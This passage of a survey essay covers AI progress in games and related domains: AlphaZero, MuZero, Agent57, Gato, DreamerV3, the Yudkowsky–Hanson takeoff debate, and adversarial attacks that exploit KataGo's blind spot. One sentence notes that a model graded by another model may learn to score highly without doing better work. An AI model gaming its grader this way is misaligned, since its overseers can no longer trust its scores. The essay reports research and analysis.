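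Even so, the structure of board games helps explain AlphaZero's success. Silver and colleagues report that they gave it a network whose inputs and outputs matched the grid of the board, and perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. They also trained a separate copy for each game. AlphaZero's method is general across board games with known rules, but that is a narrow class. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, had to learn its own model of the game instead of receiving the rules, but it still trained on games with an automatic score.

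Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if a Go program could do as well after similar training without convolution or something that served the same purpose. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that doesn't have convolution's built-in focus on local patterns. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans if it searches 32,768 positions per move. But it learned more slowly than a convolutional program and played worse with the same computation. So a Go program can do without convolution, but less efficiently, much as Marcus expected.

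### Beating superhuman Go programs

Tseng and colleagues built the transformer program to find out whether it shared a weakness of other Go programs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, had found the weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an attacker against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the attacker began to win. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

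Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. A simple rule about passing stopped it completely. They then trained a new attacker against the corrected program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This attacker leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

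The attacker loses to amateurs at Go. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from its games and used it without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developer then started a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it won again after further training. Tseng and colleagues later attacked newer versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For one defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other defence was the transformer. Each row below gives the result of an attacker trained or retrained for that target.

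| Target | Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice that included newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo, retrained | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
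| Transformer program | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when the program searched 4,096. None of the defences removed the weakness, even though a novice can learn to avoid the trap after a short explanation.

These results limit what we can conclude when an AI overtakes humans in a domain. Elo ratings are based on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C. By the Elo formula, an attacker that wins 97% of its games against KataGo should be rated about 600 points above it. Yet amateurs beat the attacker, even though KataGo beats professionals. A superhuman rating therefore reflects results against the usual opponents, and a system with such a rating can still fail in ways that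 no competent person would. This hardly matters for Go itself, since KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it for years without anyone, as far as Wang and colleagues know, exploiting the weakness. It matters more for general capability, where a system will often face situations unlike those it trained on.

The likely cause of this weakness is self-play, which is a problem for anyone who extrapolates from Go. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play and rule out convolution, since the transformer has the same weakness. A program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never reach the positions where those habits fail. If they are right, AlphaGo Zero could learn Go in three days because the game can be learned through self-play, but learning that way also left a gap in what such programs learn.

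### Mathematics, code and work that is hard to check

Since 2024, AI developers have trained language models in a similar way. They have the model attempt a mathematical problem many times and check each attempt automatically, either by comparing the answer with a known one or by verifying every line of a formal proof. For code, they run the software against a set of tests. *Reinforcement learning*, or training by reward, then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers use this method for much of the training of *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer.

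In mathematics and coding, as in Go, attempts can be scored automatically and repeated easily. But the model starts from an enormous amount of human writing, so it has far more prior knowledge than AlphaGo Zero had. It has no opponent that improves along with it, so someone has to keep supplying problems of the right difficulty. The score is also less reliable, because faulty code can pass an incomplete set of tests and bad reasoning can produce the right number.

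Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the pace of progress on four measures. Three were indexes: Epoch AI's own, which combines many tests, one of mathematics tests, and one based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. The fourth was the time horizon published by METR, an AI evaluation group. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and compared how well they predicted later results.

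Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. For those three, the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and for other models. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But Epoch AI warns that these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Progress on tasks that are hard to verify may not have sped up as much.

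WeirdML showed no acceleration even though a computer scores it too, so automatic scoring evidently isn't enough by itself. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Developers increased the computation models use to answer around the time they expanded reinforcement learning, so Epoch AI can't separate the two causes. It tested hardly any tasks that are difficult to check, so its warning identifies a gap in the evidence and doesn't show that progress on such tasks is slow.

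A domain's structure can also change. Formal proof languages let computers check arguments that only experts could judge before, and better simulators could do something similar for parts of chemistry. Developers can also have one model grade another's work, though the graded model may then learn to get high scores without doing better work. The ratings below are rough judgements about domains as they are now. Those for law, management and laboratory science are based on how people usually do such work, since Epoch AI's measures don't cover them. The last column covers only whether AI could learn quickly by practising against a score, and skills that a model brings from other domains could change the answer.

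| Domain | Exact rules | Fast, accurate simulator | Full information | Discrete moves | Automatic score | Should a fast crossing recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a suitable method and enough computation |
| Mathematics | Yes, in formal proofs | Yes, a proof checker | Yes | Yes, symbols | Yes for proofs and answers, no for choosing good questions | Yes for solving stated problems |
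| Software | Yes, the programming language | Usually, by running the code | Of the code, but not of what users want | Yes, text | Partly, through tests | Yes where tests are thorough, less so for design |
| Law | Written, but open to interpretation | No | No, facts are often in dispute | Text, but with open-ended strategy | No, verdicts are slow and contested | No, except in narrow tasks with agreed answers |
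| Management | No | No | No | No | No, results are slow and have many causes | No |
| Laboratory science | Partly known | Only for some systems | No | Partly | Sometimes, but experiments take time | Only where simulation or automated measurement is good |

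## The dispute over AlphaGo Zero: one simple method or many tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a public debate in 2008 about how quickly AI would outgrow human abilities. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind within weeks or hours. He called this "foom", and the debate became known by that name. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth enormously, but through many firms and systems improving together. When DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his side, and Hanson replied that it was hardly evidence at all.

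### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what makes an AI capable. In Yudkowsky's recollection, Hanson attributed capability mostly to accumulated knowledge and special-purpose parts from many companies, and little to "architecture", the basic design of a mind. Yudkowsky had cited humans and chimpanzees as a case where a better design made a huge difference. Hanson replied that this was a one-time gain, which came from humans becoming able to accumulate culture.

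Yudkowsky's post on MIRI's site argues that AlphaGo Zero fits badly with Hanson's view. Go players had developed opening patterns and tactics over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero played better without them. It was simpler than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two, and DeepMind built it without a market of suppliers. In two years, Go programs had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without any program improving itself. Yudkowsky had mostly relied on self-improvement to argue for a foom, but he concluded from this case that AI could advance that fast without it.

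He granted that AlphaGo isn't a general AI, and that people do something that makes them much more general. But he argued that if capability gains will be slow, domain-specific and dependent on many suppliers even once AI has that generality, a system without it shouldn't look like AlphaGo Zero. He also anticipated the objection that the real world, unlike Go, contains facts that nobody can discover by self-play. He replied that this rules out a fast takeoff only if AI also can't absorb those facts quickly from people, who learn them from each other.

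This argument has two weaknesses. The two years start when Go programs were already near the top of the human range, decades after they had overtaken beginners. DeepMind's lead in Go was also short. KataGo was publicly available by 2019, so the method spread much as Hanson would expect.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson asked whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world combined, across tasks as broad as the world economy. He pointed out that simple tools that beat people at particular tasks are common in computing. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a formula to data, often predicts better than people can, but none of these tools brought general AI close. He considered AlphaGo Zero a new tool of this kind and doubted that it was anywhere near the last one needed for general AI.

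Most software solves problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and Hanson thought managing that complexity was usually the main difficulty. Design can matter a lot within one tool, but in a large system the details matter more. He conceded that enough good tools might make the complexity unnecessary, and that the team that found the last one needed might then get far ahead of everyone else. He didn't believe this would happen, but he agreed that neither side could easily prove its case.

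A reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had done more than add a tool, because it replaced many hand-built parts of earlier game programs. Hanson answered that he was treating it as a step from N simple general tools to N + 1. Both descriptions are correct, because AlphaGo Zero replaced many methods within Go but added only one to the long list used across the whole economy. Another reader suggested that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would settle the matter. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero was at most an early example of this trend.

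### The estimate of centuries

Hanson also argued that progress averaged over all domains had been slow, based on an informal survey he describes in *AI Progress Estimate*. At a 2012 conference, he asked a few researchers how far their field had come in twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. They roughly agreed with his own guess of 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. He inferred that, at past rates, human-level AI was at least a century away, "and maybe a great many centuries". He kept adding answers to the survey until 2017.

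If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in twenty years and its pace never changes, the rest will take 20 × (1 − f) / f years. The last column gives this figure for some of the answers.

| Researcher | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | None | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
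| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction (such as timetabling) | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

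Hanson strengthened his survey by asking about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that researchers wouldn't judge progress by whichever areas had since done well. He also tried to average over many domains, while Yudkowsky argued from one.

But Hanson's sample was tiny and haphazard. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) describes it as people he "happened to ask". AI Impacts calculated 372 years from the answers he collected, but only 36 years when it applied the same method to a larger 2016 survey of AI researchers. Among that survey's respondents with at least twenty years in their subfield, the figure was 142 years.

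Many respondents also said the pace was not constant. The introduction to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) mentions only one who had seen acceleration, but in the survey's table, which includes later answers, four of the nine entries that address the question report it. In the 2016 survey, 67% reported acceleration. Whether the pace is constant can greatly affect a forecast. Kautz's answer implies human-level language around 2196 if the pace is constant, but he had noticed faster progress in the previous five years, and within a decade language models matched experts on many written tests.

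Extrapolating in a straight line can also imply an implausible increase in computing power. The price of computation had been falling tenfold about every 7.7 years. If progress "at past rates" includes that trend, a forecast of 372 years assumes that a dollar will buy about 10⁴⁸ times as much computation, which is beyond known physical limits. Evolution produced human intelligence with vastly less computation than this forecast implies, so the later progress will probably take far less time than the early progress suggests. If progress were proportional to the computation a dollar buys, going from 10% to 100% of the distance would take 7.7 years instead of 180.

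Nobody has shown that progress follows that rule either. Researchers might lack ideas that no amount of computation can replace, although Hanson has suggested that better algorithms often come only after better hardware. His survey is decent evidence that experts in the early 2010s thought most of the work lay ahead, but weak evidence of how many years that work would take.

### How far should the odds move?

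Bayes' rule gives a way to compare the two men's claims. It multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under that hypothesis than under its rival:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | one simple method) / P(evidence | many tools)

By 2017, AlphaGo Zero, a simple program that learned only from self-play, was far better than any human at Go. The dispute is over whether one simple method can take AI through most human skills or whether that requires a complex combination of many tools.

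The probabilities in the table are illustrative, since neither man supplied any. Yudkowsky admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress. Even his view didn't make this result likely, so the table gives it a 30% chance if he is right. The rows differ in the chance they give it if Hanson is right.

| If many tools are needed, the result is | P(evidence, one method) | P(evidence, many tools) | Likelihood ratio | Belief in one method, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
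|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very surprising | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% | 40% |
| Fairly surprising | 30% | 15% | 2 | 67% | 18% |
| Almost as likely | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |

Yudkowsky's argument depends on something like the top row, and Hanson's reply is essentially the bottom row. Hanson had said during the original debate that the sizes of insights probably follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones. If so, an occasional powerful tool would not be very surprising, which favours the lower two rows.

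Yudkowsky also claimed that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position. Such a result can support his view over Hanson's even though it surprised him. Suppose that, on a scale of how extreme the outcome is, Hanson's forecast is a bell curve centred on 0 and Yudkowsky's is one centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A result of 2 is then 4.5 times as probable on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Hanson's. But if Hanson's curve is twice as wide, because he allows for rare large insights, the ratio falls to 2.

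The choice of example weakens the evidence further. In *AlphaGo*, a discussion thread about the earlier program, a commenter objected that Yudkowsky's argument from its success "proves too much", because people could have argued the same way when programs beat champions at draughts and chess. At the time, many thought that searching through possibilities was the foundation of intelligence.

If people would have cited a simple method's success in any domain, the relevant evidence is that a simple method succeeded in at least one. With twenty independent domains and the top row's probabilities, the chance of at least one success is 99.9% if one method suffices and 64% if many tools are needed. The likelihood ratio drops from 6 to about 1.6, so someone who started at 50% should move to 61%. A fair test would also count the domains where simple methods failed. Yudkowsky's opening claim that AlphaGo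 Zero was "an element of evidence" for his position was about right, but saying that the debate could "start to settle" was too strong.

### The debate after language models

Language models are a better test than AlphaGo Zero because they handle a much wider range of tasks. Yudkowsky later said that systems that generalise had needed much less architectural complexity than he had claimed in his debate with Hanson, and that they improved quickly with more computation. He thought this made it possible to reach human-level AI without self-improvement, and more plausible that AI would then stay below superintelligence for a while before any foom. So even on Yudkowsky's view, a simple method that works across many domains doesn't necessarily mean a fast takeoff.

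*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a detailed scoring of the original debate, puts Hanson slightly ahead. The reviewer judged each prediction by whose readers would have been more surprised by the following fifteen years or so. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, which Hanson had found promising and which tried to build AI by entering facts about the world by hand. He also did better in expecting AI to arrive before software copies of human brains.

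Hanson did better on computing power. Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and had guessed that a mind of roughly human intelligence could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. But the computation used to train leading models doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and the reviewer credits this growth for much of the progress. Hanson had also expected AI designs to converge, so that one project's improvements would help others. Most developers have since settled on the transformer, which they now use for language, images and speech.

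The reviewer was less sure about the questions AlphaGo Zero raised. Language models have a fairly simple design, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and DeepMind's StarCraft program also started from human games, both of which fit Hanson's view. So Yudkowsky's point about simplicity has held up better than his point about discarding human knowledge. His reply about facts that self-play can't discover has also held up, at least for written knowledge, since language models absorb centuries of it in training.

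Yudkowsky has claimed that Hanson's view left no room for a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that he himself had argued in the debate for designs that work across many domains. The reviewer searched the debate and found a prediction that human-level AI would be general, but no clear prediction that its design would be simple. Commenters disputed other scores. The reviewer had given Hanson the point for predicting that AI systems would easily share what they had learned with each other, but one commenter thought current models are unusually bad at this. Another thought Yudkowsky was clearly ahead on general designs and short timelines, and Hanson on the importance of computation and large investments.

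Hanson has not adopted Yudkowsky's view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away and named evidence that could change his mind, including single innovations that greatly improve a system's performance. In 2024 he debated foom again with the podcaster Liron Shapira, and they discussed recent advances in AI. Shapira's *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* reports that Hanson still put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, against about 50% for Shapira. Hanson's estimate depends on many questions besides the speed of takeoff, so it doesn't show how he interprets language models.

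Hanson does not rule out rapid change, however. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his prediction, based on past changes in economic growth, that the next transition would take roughly a decade, and questions why that trend should continue. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, Hanson calls it plausible that machines will someday displace most workers, perhaps quite suddenly. He proposes financial assets that would pay out if, for example, the share of people in the labour force fell from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. Their prices would give a running estimate of when investors expect AI to take over most jobs. He believes most investors still consider that remote.

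## Single algorithms that mastered several domains

AlphaGo Zero played only Go, so Hanson could reasonably count it as one more tool. Within two months DeepMind had extended the method to chess and shogi, and by 2022 the company had a single network that could play video games, describe photographs and stack blocks with a robot arm. People call all of these systems general, but the word can mean four different things:

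- *Shared code.* Developers run the same program in every domain, but they adjust its settings and train it from scratch each time.
- *Shared settings.* They also leave the settings alone, such as the size of the network and how fast it learns.
- *Shared weights.* One trained network handles all the domains with the same weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.
- *Transfer.* A system learns a new domain faster because of the domains it has already learned.

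Only shared weights and transfer bear directly on whether AI will overtake humans in many domains at around the same time. If domains share only code, training on chess does not improve play at shogi, and someone has to train a system for each domain. Shared weights allow one better training run to improve performance in all of them at once. Transfer lets a system learn a new domain with less training, which should shorten the time between overtaking humans in one domain and the next. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that a new game can change what the controls do and what counts as success, as well as how the screen looks. A method that works on many games may therefore transfer no skill between them.

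### AlphaZero and three board games

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so the copies do not share weights. They used the same settings for every game except for the random noise that makes the program try unusual moves, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

| Game | Program to beat | Training time to pass it | Full training run | Games of self-play | Final match of 100 games |
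|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 8 hours | 34 hours | 21 million | 60 wins, 40 losses (against AlphaGo Zero after three days' training) |

People often quote the training times without mentioning the hardware. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games, so a single chip would have needed more than two years to overtake Stockfish and about four and a half to overtake AlphaGo Lee.

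AlphaZero's training hours are also a poor guide to how long AI takes to cross the human range, because other programs had already crossed it. Chess programs passed the best humans around 2006, about a decade before the strongest shogi programs did, which was shortly before AlphaZero appeared. If AlphaZero's method and hardware had come first, it would have crossed the human range in chess, shogi and Go within a day or so. A single algorithm can bring crossings close together when the domains suit it about equally well and no earlier program has crossed the human range in them.

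People also had to describe each game in a form the network could read, besides supplying the rules and a network shaped like the board. A Go position takes 17 grids of numbers, a chess position 119 and a shogi position 362. Chess and shogi need more because the program has to keep track of things like castling rights, repeated positions and captured pieces. The list of possible moves has 362 entries for Go, 4,672 for chess and 11,259 for shogi. These descriptions didn't need much care. When Silver and colleagues replaced the structured lists of chess and shogi moves with plain ones, training was slightly slower and the result was almost identical.

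*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. That claim is fair for board games if "general" means that someone can retrain the program for each new game.

### MuZero learns the rules

AlphaZero's search depends on knowing exactly what each move will do. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed this requirement. Their program, MuZero, learns three functions:

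s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns an observation, such as a board or a screen, into a hidden state s⁰, which is a collection of numbers. The function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state. The function f gives move probabilities p and a value v, as AlphaGo Zero's network does. MuZero can then search many moves ahead by applying g and f repeatedly, without running the real game.

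To train the functions, MuZero takes a stretch of real play and feeds in the actions it chose, five steps at a time. It then adjusts all three functions so that their predictions match the rewards it received, the results that followed and the moves its search ranked highest. The hidden state only has to contain what helps predict those three things, so it doesn't have to look like the board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go. Its learned model also remained effective in searches much longer than those used in training. Given ten seconds a move instead of about a tenth of a second, MuZero still played Go as well as a program that searched using the game's actual rules.

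Schrittwieser and colleagues then trained it on 57 video games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. Researchers usually report Atari results as

score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

so that 0% is no better than pressing buttons at random and 100% equals a human tester. MuZero's median over the 57 games was 2,041%, and it beat the best previous program on 42 of them. Searching ahead helped less than in Go, though, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate.

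MuZero used the same code for board games and Atari, but with different settings. It ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and its batch sizes and error formulas also differed between the two. Like AlphaZero, it started from fresh weights to learn each new game.

MuZero weakens one of the conditions behind the success in Go, since it can plan without exact rules or a perfect simulator. It still needs somewhere to practise. It trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. This took only 12 hours because many copies of the game can run at once on fast computers. Schrittwieser and colleagues left out games with hidden information, such as poker, and their model assumes that an action always has the same result.

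### Agent57 and the hardest games

MuZero had a high average score but failed completely at some games. It scored 27,469% on Beam Rider, where 100% is the human baseline, but did no better than random play on Venture. Those two scores average over 13,000%, but only 50% if every score above 100% is counted as 100%. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) prefer this capped average in *Agent57* because it reveals the games a program can't play. By their count, MuZero was above the human baseline on 51 of the 57 games.

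The remaining games tend to be hard for one of two reasons. In some, such as Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first point, so a program that only repeats actions that have earned points never begins to improve. In others, the reward comes long after the actions that earned it. Skiing, for example, adds five seconds for each missed gate, but the player learns the total only at the bottom of the hill.

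How a program handles such delays depends on its discount factor, γ, which shrinks a reward's value for every step the program has to wait. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its full value. With γ = 0.9999, it counts for 90%. An earlier program could beat the human baseline on Skiing with the higher γ, but using that γ for every game made training unstable and lowered overall results.

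Agent57 gets round this by training 32 policies, or ways of playing, and choosing among them. Policy j tries to maximise

game reward + βⱼ × novelty bonus

with its own discount factor γⱼ. The bonus rewards the program for reaching situations it hasn't seen before, so a policy with a large β explores and one with a small β plays for points. Before each game, a *bandit* algorithm picks the policy. The name comes from the problem of dividing your coins among slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm favours whichever policy has recently scored best, gives some extra credit to those it has seldom tried, and sometimes picks at random.

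On Skiing, the bandit soon settled on a high discount factor. On several other games, it chose exploratory policies at first, then moved to policies that aimed for long-term score as the program improved. Because Agent57 does this tuning itself, it can use the same settings for all 57 games without a person working out how to treat each one differently.

Agent57 was the first program to beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games. It passed the baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames each, or about 2.6 years of play. The hard exploration games took longer, and Skiing came last at 78 billion frames, or 41 years. With the same settings, the program therefore needed at least 15 times as much practice for Skiing as for most of the other games.

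Some of this spread arises because the human baselines are not equally demanding. In Skiing, the baseline is 92% of the way from random play to a perfect run, so Agent57 had to be nearly perfect to pass it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the baselines in other games may be well below what people can achieve. Beating the baseline on all 57 games therefore does not mean beating the best human at each.

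The amount of practice these algorithms needed also fell quickly. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57 with a successor that trained on far fewer frames. The successor scored higher on Asterix after 200 million frames than Agent57 did after 90 billion, but on Alien it reached only a third of Agent57's score even after a billion frames.

### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

AlphaZero, MuZero and Agent57 are trained from scratch for each game. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) note in *A Generalist Agent* that this was the usual practice, and instead train one network, Gato, to do all its tasks with the same weights. Gato is a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, which was small for a language model even then. They kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time.

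Reed and colleagues converted every kind of data into *tokens*, the units that a language model reads and writes. Text became fragments of words, pictures became patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and button presses became whole numbers. For continuous quantities such as a robot joint's position, they divided the range into 1,024 bins and used the bin number. They then trained Gato to predict the next token whenever that token was text or an action. To play a game, Gato receives part of a successful demonstration, which identifies the task, followed by the current screen. It produces an action, receives the next screen and repeats the process.

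Gato learned from 63 million recorded episodes of specialist programs, most of which had learned their own task or group of tasks by reinforcement learning. Reed and colleagues scored it on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the specialist's performance. It scored at least 50% on over 450 of 604 tasks, or about three-quarters. On the 45 tasks with a simulated robot arm, it passed 50% on 44, 80% on 35 and 90% on only three.

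Sharing weights across tasks worsened Gato's performance at this size. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of 51 Atari games. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, it beat the average human on 44. On the other seven, the specialist agents it had learned from were also below human level. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato would close the gap.

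They also tested transfer. They removed four tasks from the training data, trained smaller versions of Gato on different selections of the rest, and then gave each version a limited number of demonstrations of a missing task.

| Missing task | Earlier training on everything | Earlier training on similar tasks only | Earlier training on pictures and text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result | Second best | No help |
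| Assembly with a robot arm | Best result, by less | Second best | Worse than no earlier training |
| Collecting apples in the right order in a 3D world | No better than similar tasks only | Close to the maximum score | Some help |
| Boxing, an Atari game | No help | No help | No help |

Training on all the data improved performance on two of the four tasks more than training on similar tasks alone did. On Boxing, a network with no earlier training did best, which Reed and colleagues attributed to how different the game looks from the other data.

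A test on a real robot went much better. In all of Gato's training data, the robot stacked a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues collected 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took under three hours, and trained Gato further on them. They found that adding some simulated demonstrations helped. Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained from scratch on the 500 demonstrations succeeded once in 200. This is strong evidence of transfer, but only between similar tasks, since both used the same arm to put one block on another.

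### Was only scale missing?

Gato prompted the claim that general AI now required only bigger versions of such systems. Reed and colleagues were a little more cautious, concluding that scaling up and refining the same approach could produce "a useful general-purpose agent". They based this on comparing three networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. With the same amount of training, the larger networks did better on average across the tasks, and they also needed fewer demonstrations to adapt to new blocks.

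This evidence is encouraging but limited. The three network sizes span only a fifteenfold range, and most of the improvement was on tasks in the training data. A network could get better at imitating 604 specialists without getting much better at a new task. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on robots and simulated bodies, judges that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one framework, but reports the hope that scale would change this.

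The bigger objection is that Gato imitated specialists, which matters more to the question of pace than its scores do. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) points out that this approach works only where expert data is available. If a specialist has to master a task before Gato can learn it, Gato can't bring forward the date when AI first masters that task.

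Later work has weakened this objection but not removed it. *RoboCat* (2023) applied Gato's training procedure to 253 robot tasks. The model learned each new task from 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations, then generated more practice data for its next version, so it needed no specialist program for the new tasks. *SEAgent* (2025) describes an AI that operates computer software. Training one model on several applications at once worked less well than training a specialist for each. But when the developers trained the specialists first, taught one model from their successes and let it practise further, it outperformed the specialists combined. The generalist in this case still depended on training for one application at a time.

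### DreamerV3: no teachers, but a new network each time

DreamerV3 learns without imitating an expert, but it does not share one set of weights across tasks. Hafner and colleagues released it in 2023, and *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Like MuZero, it learns a model of its environment, but it uses the model to practise rather than to search before each move. One network predicts what will happen, a second judges how good the outcome is, and a third learns to choose actions by trying them in short imagined sequences.

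The main obstacle to using the same settings everywhere is that domains measure things on different scales. One game may give a single point for success and another 10,000. A network that learns well from the small numbers may become unstable on the large ones. DreamerV3 compresses them with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 10,000 into 9.2. The larger reward is now about 13 times the smaller one instead of 10,000 times. DreamerV3 also rescales its expected total rewards to fit roughly between 0 and 1 when they are large, and leaves them alone when they are small so that it doesn't amplify noise.

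Using the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, control of simulated robots and 3D mazes. It generally matched or beat programs that researchers had designed and tuned for each group of tasks. It also learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, a game set in a large, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to obtain twelve items in sequence, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. Earlier programs had needed recordings of human play or a hand-designed series of lessons. Every copy of DreamerV3 that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, equivalent to 58 days of play, using a single graphics chip and the default settings.

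Although DreamerV3 found diamonds during training, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) reports that it succeeds only occasionally. DreamerV3 also learns each task separately, and Hafner and colleagues leave a single model for all domains to future work. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, presents their next system, Dreamer 4, which was the first to obtain diamonds by learning only from recorded play, without practising in the game. This could help in domains where practice is slow or dangerous, if enough recordings exist.

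### Newer agents for games and robots

The newest agents combine shared weights with a much larger supply of examples. *NitroGen* (2026) trained one model on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. It extracted the players' button presses from the videos automatically, so it could use games that no specialist program had mastered. On games the model hadn't seen, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained from scratch. For example, if the model trained from scratch completed 25% of the tasks, a rate 52% higher would be 38%.

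In their survey, Luo and colleagues group this model with SIMA 2, DeepMind's agent for 3D virtual worlds (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025). Each model uses the same trained weights across commercial games. Luo and colleagues also conclude that broad training lets a model use more kinds of screens and controls but doesn't remove what is specific to each game.

Some of the more impressive results came from generous tests. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports that its agent played at a near-human level or better on most of a set of browser games it hadn't trained on. But the agent was slow, so its developers paused the games while it decided. They also reported the best of at least five runs. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its runs has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The result is decent evidence that the agent can sometimes play unfamiliar games, but much weaker evidence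 that it can do so reliably at normal speed.

Robots provide some of the clearest cases of transfer. *π0.7* (2026) had a model perform tasks on types of robot that had never done them, without further training. All the models in the comparison transferred well when rearranging objects on a fixed two-armed robot. They often had to handle the objects in a new way to suit a different body, so copying the original movements wouldn't have been enough. Fiddly tasks such as folding laundry were a harder test.

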